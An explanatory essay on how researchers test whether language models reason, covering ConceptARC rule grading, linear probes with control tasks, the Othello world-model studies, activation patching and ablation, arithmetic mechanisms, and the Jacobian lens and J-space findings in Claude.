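A correct answer can also hide a difference between people and models. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 visual analogy puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer, and judged whether the stated rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

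OpenAI's o3, given the grids as numbers standing for colours and access to programming tools, got 75.6 percent of the answers right. People, who saw the grids as pictures, got 73 percent. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in an unintended way, compared with about 7 percent of people's.

In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a grid whose colours were labelled with arbitrary numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent numbers, sorting them and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another puzzle, which required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by colour number. Its rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid.

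The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those rules had been wrong or unintended, the human figure would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than 20 points. People also never saw the colours as numbers, so they could not use that shortcut.

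A stated rule may not be the one the model used, though the answer followed from the rule in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers examined. Grading the rules also helped the models when they received pictures. In that format, o3 got only 29.2 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent, so accuracy alone understated its ability to find rules.

Several rules can fit the same few examples, so an unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one. Beger and colleagues accept that unusual rules can be useful, for instance in scientific discovery, but want models to share human concepts so that people can understand and work with them. Those are good reasons to want human-like rules, but they don't show that a model with a different rule has failed to reason.

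Researchers can test how general a model's rule is without asking whether people would use the same rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this type and gave models ten test grids for each puzzle instead of the usual few. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. Solving a single grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a general rule.

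The model's overall accuracy was 63 percent. If it had an independent 63 percent chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1 percent of puzzles. So it apparently had reliable rules for some puzzles, and on others had partial rules or applied correct ones inconsistently.

### What similar errors say about mechanism

Similar errors by people and language models are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they may seem, because models learn from text that people wrote. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects could arise because models copy the bad inferences in their training text, or because models and people independently learn to rely on believable content, which usually helps them predict text or draw correct conclusions. Only in the second case would models and people make the error for a similar reason, and even then their internal steps could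 differ. An ambiguous question could also mislead both in the same way.

The level of detail at which people and models are compared also matters. Any two test-takers will tend to agree on which broad types of question are hard, so a correlation of 0.89 across 22 groups is weak evidence about individual answers. On Studdiford and Lupyan's later scenarios, which differed only in supposedly irrelevant content, the correlation between people and Gemma was 0.40, which accounts for 16 percent of the variation. This resemblance is still interesting because simple measures of word frequency did not fully explain it, but people and Gemma could easily be using different mechanisms.

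Errors that differ from people's do not rule out reasoning either. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for the bias of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. Someone with this bias would excuse a person's grammatical error as a lapse but treat a model's as proof of incompetence.

Some critics object that humans are the only undisputed example of reasoning in language, so any test has to use them as its standard. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a good starting point, but that a system need not match them to count as competent. A mechanism that people use may be only one of several that would work. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found an example in vision, where feedback between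 stages of processing was not clearly necessary for a task that other researchers had thought required it.

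## Probing hidden states and the controls it needs

Different methods can lead to the same answers and mistakes. To tell them apart, researchers search a model's hidden states for the intermediate quantities that structured computation would need, such as the carry from the units column in 347 + 255. They usually do this with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on those states.

### How a linear probe works

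A researcher looking for the carry would take four steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand sums and save the hidden state *h* at one layer and one token position, such as the equals sign.
2. Label each hidden state "carry" or "no carry", according to the sum it came from.
3. Fit the probe, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), to most of the labelled states. *W* has a row of weights for each label. Multiplying *h* by that row and adding a number from *b* gives the label's score in the softmax. Only *W* and *b* change during fitting, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
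4. Test the probe on the remaining sums.

If the probe does much better than guessing, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the carry and that a weighted sum can extract. The model may not use this information, and it may not be the carry itself. When an addition has a carry, the numbers being added have larger last digits on average, so a probe that only detected large digits would also beat guessing.

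### Random labels

A probe can also learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A probe that can identify each word from its hidden state could memorise a tag for it. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They call this a control task, and define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

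| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags. But the large neural network can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

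*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these random tasks are unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, which rewards memorisation. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) looked the least selective by this measure, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

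Random word tags only measure how well a probe can memorise words, so researchers need a control that matches the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful cue. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

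### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

Some researchers have reported that a single direction in the hidden states separates reasoning from memorisation. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, first by comparing mathematics problems with factual questions. The mathematics problems were longer, and a classifier given only the token count classified about 96.5 percent of the questions correctly. Pairing each problem with a factual question of nearly the same length left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe with 1,024 weights. Nabi then added more datasets and matched the overall distribution of lengths, which gave 400 examples.

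| Classifier | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| Text length only | 64.8 |
| Word frequencies only | 96.0 |
| Probe on hidden states | 99.8 |
| Probe fitted to random labels | 48.8 |

The last row shows that the procedure alone does not produce high scores. The second row casts doubt on the original claim, because counting words, without any language model, separates the two groups almost as well as the probe does. The probe may therefore have detected mathematical vocabulary. Nabi accepts this and claims only that the direction separates these two groups of tasks. A better test would use similarly worded questions on the same subject that differ only in whether the answer has to be worked out.

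The direction also changed after further training with reinforcement learning. A new probe fitted to the resulting model was still 99.5 percent accurate, but its direction had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with the old one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

A probe can also detect sentence structure instead of meaning. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that Larry did something unusual, while "Larry stopped the car" does not. In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026), a probe distinguished these two kinds of sentence with up to 100 percent accuracy. Probes were also 87.5 to 97.5 percent accurate at picking out sentences like "The chef wanted the butter to melt", which have a similar structure but no such suggestion, so the original probe had mostly detected the extra clause.

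One way to limit such shortcuts is to test a probe on a kind of material it was not fitted on. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this by holding out one type of scenario at a time, and also uses shuffled labels and word frequencies as controls.

### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known probing experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

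Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". They never gave the model the rules, showed it the board or told it that a board existed. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, against 93 percent before training. They also trained a copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent, so it had not simply memorised games.

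They then fitted 64 probes, one for each square, to predict whether the square was black, white or empty. As a control, they fitted the same probes to an untrained copy of the network, whose random weights still pass on some information about the moves. Linear probes on the trained network were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent on the untrained one. At the best layer, probes that were small neural networks were wrong 1.7 percent of the time on the trained network and 26.2 percent on the untrained one.

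Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not convince her, because the hidden states might hold only a compressed list of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board from that list. The untrained network is partial evidence against this, since the same kind of probe could not work out the board from its hidden states. But training might have put the list of moves into a form the probe can use more easily.

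Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by editing the hidden states. They took a game in progress, adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and then let the model finish its prediction. If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they took the model's top *N* predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board could not arise in any legal game, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

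The impossible boards are the hardest to explain by lookup, because no list of moves in the training data could have led to them. The researchers changed one square, and the model's set of predicted moves changed as the rules require. The test resembles changing the carry in a sum and checking that the later digits change to match.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then showed that linear probes work after all if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Their accuracy reached 99.6 percent, compared with 75 percent for "black", "white" and "empty". Whether "mine" means black or white changes with every move, and a linear probe can't account for this by adding fixed weights for whose piece it is and whose turn it is.

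They could also edit the board by simple addition,

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

where *d* is the probe's direction for, say, "mine" on a given square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Mitchell found this result much more impressive, and more so after she and some collaborators had tried to disprove it and failed.

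The linear probes in the first study failed because of the labels, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists this as a known limit of probing, since a probe can only test for properties the researcher chose in advance.

Even 99 percent accuracy in predicting an Othello board can mean little if most of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a baseline that assumes discs never change colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 percent of the gap between that baseline and the best possible score, so it must have been reading the results of the flips, which are the hard part of tracking the board.

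### How the model works out the board

Mitchell describes a 2024 project in which student researchers looked at how the model builds this representation. They found units that seem to apply very local rules, such as that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. These rules are sometimes wrong, but other rules correct the errors. The students conjectured that the model combines a great many of these rules instead of using a compact procedure. Mitchell doubts that such a collection could adapt to, for example, a 10 × 10 board.

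This is a good objection to the idea that the model thinks about Othello as a person would, but a transformer could hardly do so. A person updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, and theirs had 8 layers for games of up to 60 moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version. The local rules together give a nearly perfect board for ordinary games, and the model's moves depend on that board. The evidence for structured computation is therefore stronger for the step from board to move than for the step from moves to board.

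The model does not always seem to work out legal moves from its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full correct board. This happened more often as the game went on. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

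Predicting legal moves is a weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. The paper proposes two stricter tests. When two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. When the sequences lead to different positions, the model should identify the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

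They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were possible, and the hidden states appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the street map implied by the predictions included impossible streets and flyovers, and the models' route planning failed when the researchers added detours. A successful probe for the current location is therefore poor evidence that a model represents how locations connect.

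### Other models and other rules

In 2025, other researchers trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar, so the original result was not limited to one small network.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost two discs in a trapped line change colour. If Black traps three white discs, all three turn black in the ordinary game, but the middle one stays white in the variant. The same list of moves therefore leads to two different boards. Early in a game, the list is often legal under both sets of rules, so the model has to allow for both boards.

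The model mostly used one representation for the two games. Probes fitted to one game could edit the model's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as probes fitted to that other game. From layer 5 onwards, a further probe could estimate with about 90 percent accuracy which game was likely. To test whether the model used this estimate, the researchers measured the probability it gave to moves that were legal in only one of the games. The ordinary game's moves received 48 percent of that probability. Editing the components that carry the estimate in one direction raised this share to 68 percent, and editing them in the other reduced it to 1 percent. A similar edit at layer 5 alone changed the predicted moves but left the board representation almost unchanged, so the model keeps the board position partly separate from the choice of rules.

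Another experiment used scrambled names for the squares in half of the games. The directions for the two sets of names looked unrelated at first, but after a single rotation at each layer their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The model had apparently learned the same board separately for each set of names.

The model did not always keep two boards. A different variant's training games almost never included long lists of moves that were legal in both games. On such lists, probes for the ordinary board were about 99 percent accurate, while probes for the variant's board were only 67 percent accurate.

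### What counts as a world model

Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data, such as a game board. Taken alone, this is easy to satisfy, because a list of all the moves would do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make it testable. First, a simple function, usually a linear probe, must be able to recover a simplified description of the world from the hidden states. They then add three conditions:

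- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can recover the description from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover it from the output.
- It is *causal* if the output, or some aspect of it, depends on the description, so that editing the description has predictable effects.

The Othello model does well on all three. Disc flips make the board a complicated function of the list of moves, different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the edits had the predicted effects.

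The first condition is harder to meet in ordinary language because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography and social structure. Researchers have found directions for places and dates in the hidden states of language models, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that the models learned these rather than just passing them on from the text.

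Their definition covers only the current state of the world and doesn't require the model to simulate what would happen next or to have a compact set of rules. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a related point about the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cited the Othello work to support the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". The experiments show that training gave one model a representation of the board, and that the model uses it. They don't show whether a trained model could work out the rules of a new game by itself.

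### Information that the model does not use

A hidden state can contain information that later layers don't use. Suppose half of its numbers describe the board, but later layers use only the other half. A probe would find the board's state, but that information would have no effect on the output. Each hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so some weighted sum of them will probably match a simple fact that the model never uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a direct check that removes the direction the probe found and measures whether the model's performance changes.

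*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how much the features a probe detects can differ from those that affect a model's behaviour. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting hidden states into features, to break down a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Switching off features that ranked high on both changed the model's output in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the same number of features that ranked high only on matching the probe and 1 percent for random features.

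A similar problem affects claims about latent reasoning, in which a model does several steps in its hidden states without writing them out. Coconut and CODI are methods that train models to do this. Instead of writing a step, the model feeds a hidden state, called a continuous thought, back in as its next input. On problems that require following links between items, earlier researchers had found that Coconut models seemed to explore several routes in their continuous thoughts and then settle on the right one, much like a search program.

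Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control model on the same schedule, but with fixed, learned tokens where Coconut feeds back its hidden states. The control showed the same search-like pattern. When they kept the feedback and disturbed the training schedule, the pattern reversed. It therefore seems to depend more on the schedule than on the feedback that was supposed to carry out the search. They also removed the thoughts altogether:

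| Percent correct | Link problems | Link problems, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

The search-like pattern appeared on the link problems, where the models did just as well without the thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI clearly depended on the thoughts, although both were built on the small GPT-2 and were not very accurate to begin with.

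A model that succeeds without its thoughts might still use them when they are present, because networks often have more than one way to reach an answer. Aswal and colleagues tested for this with activation patching. On the link problems, copying the thoughts into a run on a different problem did not restore the original answer at all, but copying the question's hidden states largely restored it.

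## Removing or replacing internal activity

To find out which information a model uses, researchers change its hidden states as it runs and measure the effect on the output, as they did with the Othello model's internal board.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation means removing part of the model's activity. A researcher might set the output of an attention head to zero, or remove a single direction from the hidden states. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the edited state is

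*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

If removing a supposed "carry" direction made a model fail on sums with a carry but had no effect on other sums, this would be good evidence that the model uses that direction for carrying. If the model failed on every sum, the edit might just have damaged it.

Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the clean prompt, "347 + 255 =", and save the hidden states. The answer is 602.
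2. Run the corrupted prompt, "342 + 255 =". It has no carry from the units column, and the answer is 597.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one hidden state with the clean one from the same layer and position.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.

If the model writes each number as a single token, a convenient measure is *z*(602) − *z*(597), the difference between the two answers' scores. Researchers usually normalise it:

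effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 after the patch. The effect is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75, so patching this one hidden state reversed three quarters of the drop from 5 to −3. An effect of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean that it fully restored the clean result.

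The patched state might hold the digit 7 rather than the carry. A stricter test takes the hidden state from a different sum with a carry, such as "118 + 635 =". If that state holds only the carry, patching it into "342 + 255 =" should give 607, which is the answer to neither sum.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states to strengthen a concept, or subtracts it to suppress the concept. The Othello edits that worked by simple addition are an example.

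Any of these edits can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so a wrong answer may only mean that the edit broke something. A specific answer that researchers predicted in advance is stronger evidence, because an edit is much less likely to produce it by accident. Researchers also need to compare each edit with an equally large edit to random directions or components, because a large enough random edit will harm almost any ability.

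Models can also compensate for an edit. If two components both hold the carry, removing either one may change nothing, while patching either one into the corrupted run may restore the answer. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the removed component.

### How models add

Three studies used these methods on arithmetic and seem to support different hypotheses. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of several open models that do arithmetic. They found a small set of important neurons, the individual units in the second step of each layer. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and raises the scores of answers that fit. One neuron might favour answers between 600 and 610 and another answers that end in 2, so together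 they would pick out 602. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more orderly. Their models represented each whole number *a* from 0 to 99 as a point on a helix, with one coordinate for the number's size and pairs of coordinates for its position on several circles:

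cos(2π*a* / *T*), sin(2π*a* / *T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with *T* = 10, a number's position depends only on its last digit. The model can add two numbers by adding their angles. For 6 + 9, six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths makes one and a half turns, which ends at the same place as 5. The researchers rebuilt hidden states from the helix formula and patched them into the models, which worked nearly as well as patching in the real ones. This is evidence that the models use structured computation, at least for numbers in that range.

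Both groups studied the model GPT-J, and both descriptions of it could be right. A neuron that responds to numbers with a certain remainder may be taking its input from one of the circles, so an apparently separate trick could be part of a general method.

The third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), produced the account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. The researchers used transcoders, which substitute for the second step of a layer. They train a transcoder to produce the same output as the original step from the same input, but through a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

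In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the exact path for addition included features for particular pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9. These features work like a small memorised table of single-digit sums. One of them was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which can be found by adding the volume number to the year the journal began. This reuse is evidence against the model looking up whole sums. It seems to retrieve small facts and combine them in a way that carries over to new cases. This is closest to structured computation, with a rough estimate as one of its parts.

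Attribution graphs explain only some of what a model does. Transcoders don't reproduce the original activity exactly, so the graphs contain error terms for whatever is missing. The graphs also treat the earlier tokens that the attention step drew on as fixed, and don't explain why it drew on them. Lindsey and colleagues also made graphs for rhyming verse and for questions that combine two facts, but they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are probably among the cases the method handles best.

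### Reading words the model has not written

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to find representations that a model can use in many contexts. The researchers looked for concepts that Claude was ready to put into words, whether or not it did.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what would happen if a hidden state changed very slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how such a change at position *t* would affect the final layer's hidden state at that position and every later one. They averaged the results over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

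*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result and apply *W*, the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final hidden state into token scores:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*_ℓ*h*))

This gives a ranked list of the tokens that the hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. The effect is averaged across passages because in a single passage it would also depend on what that passage is about.

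An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*_ℓ and applies *W* directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing. *J-Space* (2026), a post on the Hugging Face community blog, compares it with the Jacobian lens on Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, and body parts such as "legs" and "claws" appeared in later layers.

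Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers, the order the calculation requires. Patching experiments showed that the same layers mattered for the answer. A model that had only stored the answer would not need to produce 21 and 42 first.

### The size of the J-space

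The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the hidden states. There are more directions than numbers in a hidden state, so some mixture of them can produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that a mixture of only a few directions can produce, usually no more than 25, all with positive weights. A hidden state's J-space component is the part that such a mixture can match.

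In Claude Sonnet 4.5, useful words appeared in the lens from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers. In these layers, a typical hidden state contained about 25 active directions, but they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. Most of what the model represents, including much of the information it uses to track grammar and layout, is outside the J-space.

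The J-space holds fewer than 25 separate ideas at a time. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present there at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were present after it had read only the first few. The model was probably representing the idea of animals through many animal words at once, rather than remembering 80 items.

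### Swapping one concept for another

Claude answers "8" when asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether Claude uses it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the hidden state pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two amounts. If they were 3 and 0.5, the edit would be

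*h*′ = *h* − 2.5*v*(spider) + 2.5*v*(ant)

Claude then answered "6". On 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" direction might have contained a little of the answer "6", so that the edit inserted the answer itself. If so, replacing "spider" with "ant" should take effect at the same depth as replacing "8" with "6". The animal swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, so the model seems to have used the animal before working out the number of legs.

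The researchers also checked whether the J-space component mattered more than the rest of the hidden state. They found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it in different ways, and split this direction into two parts. The J-space part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of its variance. They then tried swaps on 90 questions:

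| What the researchers swapped | Predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the separately found direction | 61% |
| The rest of that direction | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the larger part works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. This is strong evidence that Claude answers such questions using an intermediate concept. It still retrieves the facts that spiders spin webs and have eight legs, but it combines them instead of looking up a stored answer to the whole question.

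Swaps were less reliable in a broader test. If a model uses the same representation of France to answer questions about its capital, language and continent, swapping "France" for "China" should change all three answers to the correct ones for China, and in one example it did. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and none of 48 for numbers.

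Failures were most common when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. Either would limit what one can infer from reading "21" and "42" in the lens, so the patching evidence for that calculation is more important.

Other swaps affected some uses of a fact but not others. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's internal activity while it read a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were the same in all but a few cases across eight passages.

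Claude can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width without any count appearing in the lens. When Claude was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke its lines. A model can therefore use the same information by more than one route, so an edit that fails on one task does not show that the information plays no part in another.

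### Removing the J-space

The swaps changed one concept at a time. To find out what the J-space does in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at every token position across a band of layers, and widened the band to strengthen the ablation. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those might simply have stopped the model from writing the answer.

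Sonnet 4.5 had answered nearly all the two-step questions correctly. Under the strongest ablation, its accuracy fell to almost zero. Other tasks divided as follows:

| Little or no change, even under the strongest ablation | Fell well below the score of an unedited Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step factual questions |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Trivia questions without answer options |
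| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation and summarising |
| Classifying sentiment | Decoding ciphers and completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

Claude's text also stayed fluent. The ablation usually changed its predictions much less on ordinary documents than on two-step questions. When the predictions did change, Claude tended to write a plausible but generic continuation, for example after losing track of the subject of a medical paper.

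In the trivia test, Claude could still recognise correct answers among options and find them in a text, but it had trouble producing facts without such help, even though trivia questions often need only one step. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore oversimplifies when it lists recalling simple facts among the things that mostly bypass the J-space.

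Most of the tasks on which Claude still did well after the ablation have short answers from a fixed set or a given passage, while most of those on which it did worse require it to compose an answer. The ablation might therefore have harmed open-ended answering more than reasoning. A result on GSM8K, a grade-school arithmetic test, is evidence against this, because the ablation harmed Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Writing out the working takes more composing, but it also means Claude no longer has to keep the intermediate results in its hidden states.

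At one ablation strength, the researchers compared removing J-space directions with removing random ones. This is a lenient comparison because they also found that the next layer amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, so removing them would probably disturb the model more, whatever they represent. In a separate test, J-space ablation made Claude's descriptions of experience flatter and more mechanical, while other disturbances of the same size left them almost unchanged. Matching the size of the disturbance is a better control, although this test doesn't measure reasoning.

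Another test used 63 short descriptions, such as one that mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower without naming France. Claude had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier layers of the band hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. A closer control, which suppressed a different concept of the same kind with an edit of equal size, raised the error rate much less. General damage would not explain this difference, so the representation of France helps Claude avoid the obvious answer.

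The researchers also looked for attention heads that copy J-space content from one token position to others. When they removed the top 1 percent of these heads, 67 percent of the words in the lens's top 25 stayed there in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 percent when they removed random heads from the same layers. Claude's most likely next word changed at 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. The copying heads seem to matter more for what is in the J-space than for most ordinary predictions.

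### Whether it is a workspace

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all the processors. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. For the dispute about reasoning, the important claim is that Claude has a shared store where it can keep intermediate results and use them for different purposes.

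In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, regard the study as a landmark. They consider the J-space a good match for one of their two requirements for consciousness, that information be available for flexible use. They see only early signs of the other, that a system monitor itself.

Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues added a test for this after Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a numerical blend of two country names. In early layers, the hidden states reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, they were usually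 close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this looks like a sudden transition, but they still don't know whether the J-space has limits like those of the human workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache point out a larger difference between the brain and a transformer. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. Successive layers may partly make up for the lack of loops, as in the calculation that went through 21 and 42, and so may the tokens the model writes and reads back. Dehaene and Naccache also report a preliminary test in which a word at the start of a list determines the last word. Ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

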